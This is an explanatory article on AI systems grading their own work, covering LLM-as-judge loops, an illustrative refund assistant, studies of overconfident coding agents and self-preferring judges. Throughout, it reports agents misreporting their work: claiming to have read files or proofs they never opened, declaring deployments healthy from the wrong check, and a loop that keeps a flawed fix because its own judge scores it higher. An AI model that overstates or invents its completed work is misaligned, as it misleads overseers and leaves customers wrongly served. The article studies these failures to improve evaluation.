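# When AI systems grade their own work: self-assessment bias, circular evaluation and outside measures of quality

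## How an AI system comes to grade its own work

Self-grading means that a language model judges work produced by itself, another copy of itself, or a closely related model from the same family. Language models are programs that learn from large bodies of text to write text of their own. Companies now build agents on them, systems in which the model also calls tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and carries out a task in several steps. People or ordinary software can check how well an agent does its task, but developers very often use a language model instead. The model or agent that does the task is the generator, and the model that scores, ranks or approves the result is the judge. Some systems also use the judge's verdicts to rewrite their own instructions or code, and the same judge then decides whether the rewrite helped.

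### The loop, and a refund assistant that runs it

A hypothetical online shop uses a language-model assistant to decide refund requests. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and either issues a refund through a payment tool or refuses. It works from a page of written instructions. The shop's policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery, but the instructions include only "30 days", and the assistant counts from the day of the order.

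The assistant acts as the generator in this loop when it handles requests. After each conversation, a second copy of the same model acts as the judge, reading the record and scoring its quality from 1 to 10. Customers complain that the assistant refused them wrongly. In the diagnosis step, the assistant reads a batch of complaints and concludes that its refusals are too curt. It then writes a fix, which is a change to a system's instructions, memory, code or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) meant to improve the system. The new instructions tell it to apologize and explain the policy patiently. The judge scores a fresh batch of conversations, and the average rises from 7.4 to 8.3. The shop's acceptance rule, a condition set in advance for keeping a fix, requires only a higher average than before. The fix therefore stays, and the assistant reports the higher score to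 the manager, even though it still counts the 30 days from the wrong date.

Companies already sell the parts of the system in this story. In November 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). *CX Score is now more actionable than ever* (2025), from the support-software company Intercom, describes a counterpart to the model-made quality score. It automatically rates customer conversations, including the quality of the agent's answers, and gives reasons for each score. Intercom also advertises AI that helps make the improvements it suggests. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, so they establish that the loop exists commercially but not how well it works. Digital Today relayed an IBM vice president's account of a customer-service agent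 that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

Research systems spell out the diagnosis and the fix in more detail. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an agent works from a "playbook" of rules. After a failure, an editor model receives the playbook, the problem, the agent's full response and the correct answer. It must state in a few sentences what went wrong and which part of the playbook contributed, then revise the rules without mentioning that problem. The prompt-writing agent in *SePO* (2026) compares results under the old and new instructions and looks for cases that the old ones got right and the new ones got wrong. Both editors work from results that someone has already marked right or wrong, while the refund assistant has only complaints and its own reading of them.

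By default, one model often fills every role in an optimisation loop. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, notes that a single agent in a conventional loop may read its environment, propose a change, judge it and apply it. His own system, which he ran for months on contract review, compliance review and code-quality assessment, divides these tasks among separate components. A critic diagnoses failures but may not propose new wording. An optimizer drafts a small patch but cannot apply it. A "teacher" grades the text of the patch against a rubric. An orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs the tests and applies the patches that pass.

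His acceptance rule is worth setting out because it shows where a judge's opinion enters. Let S be the current instructions, p a proposed patch, and S⊕p the instructions after patching. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes a set of mechanical checks and 0 if it fails, T(p) is 1 if the teacher approves, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

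and keeps it only if

R(S⊕p) ≥ R(S).

A teacher's approval therefore cannot override a failed mechanical check, and nobody's reading of a patch counts as evidence that it works, because R comes from running the patched system. In the free-form contract work, however, a case passes when a language model agrees that the output satisfies a written assertion, and every role in Wahi's system runs on one model family. Even his ground truth, the correct answers used to check judgements, comes partly from a model. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match them labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that his paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark. Splitting the roles limits what any one component can do, but does not by itself provide an independent judgement.

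### Why the judge is so often a model

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) and were the first to study it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to evaluate chat assistants. A request for a travel blog post, for example, has no single right answer, so a program with fixed rules can hardly grade the response, and older metrics that count words shared with a reference answer fail for the same reason. Human raters can grade it, but they are slow and expensive. The researchers therefore tried strong models as stand-ins and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

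Much later work relies on that number, but it measures only agreement about which of two chat answers people prefer. It does not show whether a judge can tell if a customer was owed a refund, a question that a pleasant, well-organised reply may get wrong. Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs that judges favour their own answers, but could not settle the question with the data they had.

The practice spread anyway. *FairJudge* (2026) traces its development from the 2023 benchmarks to models trained specifically to judge, such as JudgeLM and Prometheus. *AgentEvolver* (2025), a system for agents that train themselves, offers a model judge as a fallback source of reward when a developer's environment has none. In a commercial setting, Intercom argues for model grading because surveys do not cover every conversation, and a change in their timing or phrasing can change the result even when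 the support has stayed the same.

The idea that a model might judge its own output in order to improve it has a separate origin. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model with three prompts. Given a task x, the model M writes a first answer y₀. A feedback prompt then shows M the task and its latest answer and asks for specific, actionable criticism:

fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ),

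where ‖ means that the pieces of text follow one another in the prompt. A third prompt gives M all the earlier answers and criticisms and asks for a better answer. The cycle stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the model's own feedback signals that no more work is needed.

Across seven tasks, the revised answers scored about 20 percentage points higher than the first attempts on average. In mathematics, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback step: in 94% of instances, ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematical work was "everything looks good". When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points. The model could therefore use the information that an answer was wrong, but it mostly failed to identify wrong answers itself.

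Most of the evidence that Self-Refine helped came from outside the loop, through blind human comparisons and task metrics such as the share of problems solved. Code readability was a partial exception, because GPT-4 estimated the proportion of well-named variables, including in code that GPT-4 had written. Self-Refine changes only the current answer, whereas the refund assistant changes its standing instructions, so a mistaken verdict by the assistant affects every later customer.

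### What a judge returns

The shop's judge uses what Zheng and colleagues call single-answer grading, which gives each piece of work its own score. This costs little to run, but it can miss small differences between two replies. Scores may also shift when the judge model changes, so a 7.4 from last month's judge and an 8.3 from this month's may not be on the same scale.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well for small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly (ten versions of the instructions make 45 pairs), and the order of the answers affects the verdict. When researchers swapped the order in pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they asked once in each order and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

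Yes/no criteria break quality down into statements that are either true or false. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. A model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and grounded its response in the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity. The guide recommends a separate judge for each dimension, with the option to answer "Unknown". Someone who knows the right answers can count how many yes/no verdicts were wrong, but it is hard to say what would make a score of 7.4 wrong.

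A judge may also receive a reference answer to compare against, which can matter more than the form of the verdict. In a very small test of ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. The shop's judge has no reference answer and reads the same ambiguous "30 days" as the assistant.

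### How close the judge is to the generator

In the closest arrangement, the assistant finishes with a customer and is then asked, in the same conversation, to rate what it has just done. Everything it wrote earlier, including the count from the order date, is still part of its input.

A fresh copy is the same model started on a new prompt, and it sees only what the developer passes to it. The judge in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) works this way, giving each rating in a single exchange with no context from earlier rounds. It scores on a whole-number scale from 0 to 4, and its prompt forbids it to suggest edits, which are the job of a separate "prompt engineer" model. A fresh copy isn't committed to anything said in the earlier conversation, but it has the same weights, so it may well misread a phrase that the model misread before.

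A judge from the same family is a larger, smaller or newer model from the same developer, and it probably shares much of its training with the generator. All of these arrangements count as self-grading, but grading by an unrelated model from another developer does not. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied judges from several providers that decided whether a new version of an agent was better than the old one, as the copy does in the refund example. Li writes that software teams increasingly make release decisions this way and assume, usually without saying so, that if the judge stays fixed, a difference in scores reflects a difference in success.

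Choosing what the judge reads is separate from choosing which model judges. Li randomised whether judges of coding work saw the agent's confident closing message and found no average effect on how often they accepted failed code. In the refund case, it matters more whether the judge sees the policy, because an unrelated judge given only the assistant's instructions, with their bare "30 days", could easily repeat the assistant's mistake.

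### Fixed rules and independence

A manager who distrusts the 8.3 will probably ask for something more objective, usually a deterministic signal. A fixed rule computes this signal from records of what happened, with no model judging the work. Anthropic advises developers to use deterministic graders where possible, since they are fast, cheap and reproducible. In its guide's example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says that the flight is booked.

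A measure computed by a fixed rule can still depend on the system under test. Suppose the refund assistant also writes automatic tests for its own refund rule. One test describes an order that the customer placed 31 days ago and received 25 days ago, and the expected result is a refusal. The assistant refuses, so the test passes every time. Running the test involves no model's judgment, but the assistant based the expected result on its own misreading of the policy.

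A real customer in that position might receive a courteous refusal and leave one star. Another might leave three stars or ignore the survey, so no fixed rule produces the rating. But the customer knows when the parcel came, independently of how the assistant counts days.

| | Independent of the assistant | Dependent on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rule** | Payment records compared with delivery dates, under a rule that staff wrote from the policy | Tests that the assistant wrote; a count of cases it marked "resolved" |
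| **No fixed rule** | Customer ratings; a staff member's review of a sample | The quality score from a copy of the assistant's model |

Evaluation is circular when a system's score depends on that system's own judgement, so an error in the work can also keep the score from revealing it. An independent measure removes this circularity. If the shop replaces the copy's score with the assistant's own tests, the counting error is still in both the work and the check, whereas customer ratings could reveal it, though noisily. Determinism also helps because the same records always give the same number, so a change in the number cannot come from variation in a judge's answers.

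A measure can have both properties and still be wrong. Staff can misread a policy, just as an assistant can, and a database can record a refund that should never have gone out. Li takes reference results from software tests and database states, but calls them reference standards rather than ground truth because the tests are noisy and a degenerate agent can game the database check.

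## Why models overestimate their success and report work they did not do

Unlike the shop's quality score, a probability can be checked. If the assistant states how likely each of its decisions is to be correct, the shop can later compare those probabilities with how often the decisions were right. Researchers have done this with agents that write software, using tests to determine whether the work succeeded, and found that the stated probabilities were far too high. Other researchers have compared agents' final reports with the logs of their actions and found that some reports described work the agents had not done.

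### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted event happens. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the forecaster's average prediction should equal the share of days it rains. A stricter requirement is that predictions match outcomes at each level, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate, so it measures failure on the minimum requirement.

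Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher estimates than failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 means every success has a higher estimate than every failure.

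Suppose the refund assistant decides ten requests and gets four right. If it states 80% confidence every time, its overconfidence is 40 points and its AUROC is 0.5. If it states 40% every time, its overconfidence is zero, but its estimates still don't help find mistakes. If it states 90% for the four correct decisions and 70% for the six wrong ones, its average is 78%, so its overconfidence is still 38 points, but its AUROC is 1.0. The shop could send every case below 80% to staff and catch all the mistakes. If the assistant instead states 95% for one of the wrong decisions, that decision ranks above all four correct ones. Only 20 of the 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong decision are then in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 0.83.

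A manager needs the assistant to have low overconfidence to judge how well it is doing overall, and good discrimination (higher confidence in the cases it got right than in those it got wrong) to decide which cases to review.

### Predicted and actual success in coding work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimated with actual success on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems from real code repositories that uses tests to check solutions. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agents could read files, search the code and inspect its history, but they could not run anything.

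Before the work began, an estimator saw only the task description and the repository. During the work, it saw the attempt so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch, the set of changes to the code. In a fourth version, the estimator also saw the finished patch but was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before work | Predicted at 75% of steps | Predicted after work | Predicted after a search for bugs |
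|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

In the ordinary review of a finished patch, the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate by 38 percentage points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed attempts were at 70% or above, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Predictions this high on average would produce much of that difference by themselves. Even so, 72% of failed patches in the ordinary review were rated at 70% or above, so a team that accepted every patch with such a rating would accept most of the bad ones.

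The estimates were also a poor guide to which patches were good. For estimates made after the work, AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Gemini's predictions clustered near 100% whether or not the patch worked.

Three-quarters of the way through the work, Claude's average prediction was ten points below its actual success rate, although Kaddour and colleagues write that all their results show overconfidence. Claude's doubt did little to identify failures, since average confidence fell at almost the same pace on attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, and Claude's fell slightly further on the successes. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

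The estimates made before any work began distinguished successes from failures a little better than those made after it, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the reviewer on how plausible it looks and draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one task, on the dark-mode settings of a web browser, the estimator put the chance of success at 45% beforehand and identified the main risk, that the agent would have to supply the exact name of a setting without a reference. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

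The statistics behind that example are weak. None of the three differences is significant, and the 95% interval for GPT's estimates before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models moved in the same direction, but by chance alone all three would favour the earlier estimate one time in eight. Anchoring also cannot have started the overconfidence, because the predictions were already 35 to 77 points too high before there was a patch to look at. For two of the three models, the average prediction was lower once the patch existed.

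Telling the models to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate of success. In a task from the Open Library project, another failed patch added one line that seemed to fit the surrounding code. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-seeking reviewer read further, found that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and gave it 25%.

A lower average estimate isn't necessarily better informed. The new instructions lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so the model was no better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates improved GPT's calibration far more, although it requires known outcomes. Estimates from Gemini and Claude dropped more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude), which would be expected if the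 reviewers were finding real faults. With only 100 tasks, chance could also explain those differences. The extra scrutiny raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

Agreement between the three models was weak evidence that they were right. Before the work, their estimates all fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Under the bug-finding instructions, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Models from three developers could therefore share an optimistic error, so bias towards their own work cannot be the main explanation. In a smaller comparison, Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own.

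### Other kinds of work

Similar overconfidence appears elsewhere, but it does not always come with a poor ability to tell successes from failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and all three gave figures above the observed success rate. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to justify actions they have already committed to. The figures could still help rank cases, but they would need to be recalibrated before being used as probabilities.

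The strongest evidence on ranking comes from web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five openly available models answer difficult questions by searching and reading, and report their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, far above anything in the coding study. Halfway through, no signal they tried exceeded 0.60. Agents often switched from one line of search to another, so their confidence midway often applied to a line they later abandoned. At the end, confidence was 15 points higher on correct answers and 6 points lower on incorrect ones than its average over the first 70% of the work.

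The difference between 0.85 and 0.58 may come from the tasks. A search often ends with a page that matches all the clues in the question, and the agent can see that page when it gives its number. A patch can look complete and still fail a test the reviewer hasn't seen. This is conjecture, because the two studies also used different models, and Li and colleagues took the number from the working agent, not a copy. But the refund assistant's error is closer to the coding case, since nothing in its conversation shows which date the policy refers to.

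In data analysis, a reviewing agent hedged instead of overestimating. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that had to predict how often repeating an analysis with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive conclusion. Its answers clustered between 30 and 70 out of 100. They correlated only moderately with the actual frequency when the data contained a real effect (0.34) and hardly at all when there was none (0.18). The agent was predicting the stability of a result, not success at a task, so this doesn't contradict the coding figures, but it does show that a model's moderate estimates can be as uninformative as confident ones.

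### Could faulty tests explain the gap?

The coding figures depend on the benchmark's tests, many of which were faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro were broken. The tests often require details missing from the task description, so they reject working solutions.

The case most favourable to the models is that 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and every model solved all 30, but the tests recorded them as failures. Adding 30 points would raise the success rates to 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The models' predictions after the work were still higher, by 8, 25 and 4 points.

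This bound is only approximate. OpenAI's automated review found 27% of tasks broken and its human reviewers found 34%, and at 34 points Claude's margin disappears. A random sample of 100 could also contain several more or fewer broken tasks than average. However, some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass, which would make the recorded success rates too high. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, gives a lower estimate of unsolvable tasks, 15 to 24%.

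It is also hard to believe that each model solved every broken task. Removing 30 broken tasks, all recorded as failures, gives success rates of 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. These are still well below their predictions of 73%, 77% and 61%, provided the models were about as confident on the remaining tasks as on the full set. The overestimate in ordinary review therefore looks secure for Gemini and very likely for GPT and Claude. It is less secure after a search for bugs, when GPT and Claude estimated 61% and 47%, below the 65% and 57% they would have achieved if they had solved every broken task.

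### Reports of work that never took place

An agent that gives a 73% chance of success to a patch that fails has made a poor forecast, but claiming to have read a file it never opened is a false statement about its own actions. The transcript, which logs every tool call and result, is enough to show that the claim is false. This matters for self-grading because both the judge and the manager often read the agent's account of the work.

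*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of such statements with five review jobs: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next weeks of work. For each job, the agent must write a short brief based on 100 to 519 files and state the scope of its review. The material is short enough for every proprietary model tested to take in at once. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five, which left 1,140 runs.

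A program measured coverage from the transcripts. For each file, it listed the lines that occur in no other file of that job, and it counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the agent's tool results. This rule is lenient because one line is enough and reading by subagents (helpers given part of the job by the main agent) also counts. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

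Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, and another 27.5% did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run of the proof check, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Some reports were misleading even though they contained no false sentence. One agent stated correctly that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which suggests that it had read them all, but it had not opened 85 of them.

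An agent's explicit claim to have read files it did not read is firmer evidence of misreporting than its failure to mention them. The omission is also a lesser fault, because an agent may reasonably search a large collection instead of reading all of it.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided which reports were misleading, though the 67.9% figure does not depend on its judgements. It received the agent's final message and report, along with the list of touched and untouched files. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgement eight times, all eight agreed in 91% of runs, and most disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only omitted any mention of the gap. This shows that the judge is consistent, but careful human readers might still disagree with it. The judge belongs to the same family as the model with the lowest rate, so the ranking of models deserves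 less trust than the overall pattern.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each job. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that disclosed incomplete coverage missed even more, 77%, so the false claim does not itself make an agent miss defects, but it does remove the reader's reason to look again. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when its evidence had appeared in their tool results and 2% when it had not.

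In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Smyth and colleagues stress that the misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%. But the misleading share of all reviews fell from about 46% to 30%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

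These rates come from long, tedious jobs. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably trigger the behaviour. About 55% of all 1,140 runs produced misleading reports, but that rate may not apply to a refund assistant that handles one order at a time.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a sample of 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the records that preceded each report. One researcher labelled the claims and another checked the labels. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This definition of an unfaithful report is broader than the one in OverclaimBench, and the conversations come from developers who had agreed to publish their logs,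 so the percentage describes this sample, not coding agents in general.

Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and found that 69% overstated success. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong branch of the project. Another declared a new version "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old one. A third filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been checked, then reported "All clean", although that line can appear alongside errors.

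The refund assistant could easily do something similar, such as writing that it has checked the delivery date when its only lookup returned the order date. A judge that reads the conversation but not the lookup result would have no evidence that the claim was false.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three more messages from the user. The set includes only errors that users noticed, so it probably overrepresents those that are easy to notice. The records often contain enough evidence to expose an error before anyone complains. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the records and a procedure based on their list of error types, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they gave it the same records and a one-line request.

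### Possible causes

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, it gets p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing scores better however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, the forerunner of the benchmark in the coding study.

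They propose a penalty. The instructions would set a threshold t, a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points, and "I don't know" would still score zero. An attempt is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with a 35% chance of solving a task would expect to lose about 5.5 points by attempting it, and should decline.

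The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns whether a model attempts an answer, not how likely the model says that answer is to be right. A model could guess every time and still accurately report a 35% chance of being right. The arithmetic can explain the coding results only if training for confident answers also makes these estimates less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result that suggests it might. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward preferred outputs. Calibration therefore worsened during the later training, but the result doesn't show which reward was responsible. No experiment in their paper trains a model with and without the penalty.

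A related explanation fits the false reports better. If the grader in training sees only a closing summary, a convincing claim of completion earns the same reward as completing the work. On easy tasks, the claim and the completion go together. As the work becomes longer and duller, doing it takes more effort but claiming to have done it does not, which would fit the results on OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues also describe a variant in which no grader is ever fooled. If the training tasks took so little effort that the model always did what it reported, training would not have distinguished a habit of finishing the work from a habit of saying it was finished.

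Smyth and colleagues did not test either version. They do cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. OpenAI knows its own training unusually well, but it made this diagnosis after the fact. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 94% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench, so either the remedy did not carry over to long reviews or the cause is broader. The closest experimental evidence they cite is a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make models more convincing to evaluators without a matching improvement in correctness.

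The remaining explanation, which does not require a faulty reward, is that a reviewer recognises the general shape of a good answer and mistakes it for a correct one. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual approval. In the runs that approved it, the report restated the defective step correctly, apparently substituting the standard argument for the one on the page. They offer this as an interpretation of a few reports. The closest thing to a direct test is the coding study's instructions to look for bugs. These did change the estimates, but for GPT the change was similar for good and bad patches. If GPT's main problem were mistaking plausibility for correctness, looking for bugs should have lowered its estimates more for the bad patches.

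These explanations could all be true, and no one has run the experiments that would show how much each contributes. Testing the reward explanation would mean training two copies of one model on the same long tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and the other with a grader that checks the report against the transcript. Yang and colleagues propose a similar trial, with feedback on individual claims, but leave it to future work.

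## Why judges favour their own answers and miss their own errors

In the coding study, Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own, so the overconfidence there probably had little to do with authorship. But when a judge chooses between two answers, it often picks its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality warrants, so researchers need to know how good the answers were before they can call any of these choices biased.

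### Earned and unearned preference

A judge that keeps voting for its own answers may be right. If it solves 90 of 100 problems and its rival solves 40, a perfect judge would also choose its answers most of the time. Researchers can separate favouritism from good judgement on tasks with known correct answers, but early studies used summaries and chat replies, which have no answer key, so they could not.

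Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula for it. A judge compares its own answer with another model's, and ground truth determines which is better. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those comparisons, and ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same probability in the comparisons where its own answer is worse. Then

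Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP).

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons, so Acc is 0.6, and suppose ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9. The first term is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the second is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the bias is the difference, 0.10. The judge picks its own answer 70 times, 54 correctly and 16 wrongly, although its answer is better only 60 times.

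If LSP fell to about 0.73, the judge would wrongly vote against itself 16 times and for itself 16 times. Its bias would disappear, but 32 of the 100 verdicts would still be wrong.

A positive bias does not prove favouritism either. If a judge gets 20% of comparisons wrong regardless of who wrote the better answer, and its own answer is better in only 20 of 100, it wrongly votes for itself in 16 of the other 80 and wrongly votes against itself in 4 of the 20. This gives a bias of 0.12. A weak generator gains more votes from random mistakes than it loses because its answer is more often the worse one.

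*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of preference on mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs, all with checkable answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, seeing each pair in both orders. The better a model was at a task, the more often it voted for itself (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82), and strong models usually deserved those votes. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct.

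Yet in the comparisons where Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. If it is right in 96 of 100 comparisons and votes for itself in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it votes for itself about 99 times, and about 97% of those votes are correct.

Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to defend their wrong answers. The pattern was clear in mathematics and general knowledge but less clear in programming. They take this as a sign that more capable models are more confident even when they are wrong. The difficulty of the problems may also explain it, since the few that a strong model fails are probably among the hardest in the set, and any judge would struggle with them.

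### Yes/no criteria checked by a program

A judge choosing between two answers has plenty of room to follow its taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether self-preference persists when the judge only has to say whether an output meets one specific criterion. Twelve models from five families both generated and judged the outputs, using two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests. Pombal and colleagues used 177 of these problems and made each of the 5,685 tests for them a criterion, so the judge had to say whether the code passed that test.

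Their measure starts from the false approval rate, f, the share of wrong outputs that a judge approves. Here it is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. They divide the judge's rate on its own outputs by its average rate on the outputs of models outside its family:

ratio = f(own outputs) / average f(unrelated models' outputs).

A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 2, its own failures get past it twice as often as other models' failures do. These are the results for eight of the twelve judges on the programming problems:

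| Judge | Accuracy on all verdicts | f, own code | f, unrelated models' code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
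| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but also had by far the highest ratio. Most of its roughly 70,000 verdicts were on other models' code, which it judged very well. Its own code failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly approved 128 of those failures. That is 38% of its own failures but only about 0.2% of all its verdicts, so these errors hardly affect its accuracy. The ratio is high partly because its denominator is only 1.9%. Dividing 38% by 1.9% gives about 20, whereas Claude Haiku, with the same 38% but a larger denominator, has a ratio of 1.71.

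The 97% would therefore be the wrong figure to quote if GPT-5 were grading only its own work. The ratio would be misleading too, because Gemma 3 12B showed no self-preference but approved 60% of its own failures, more than GPT-5 did. Qwen 3 235B approved very few of its own, but its 65% accuracy implies that it marked nearly half of the passed tests as failed.

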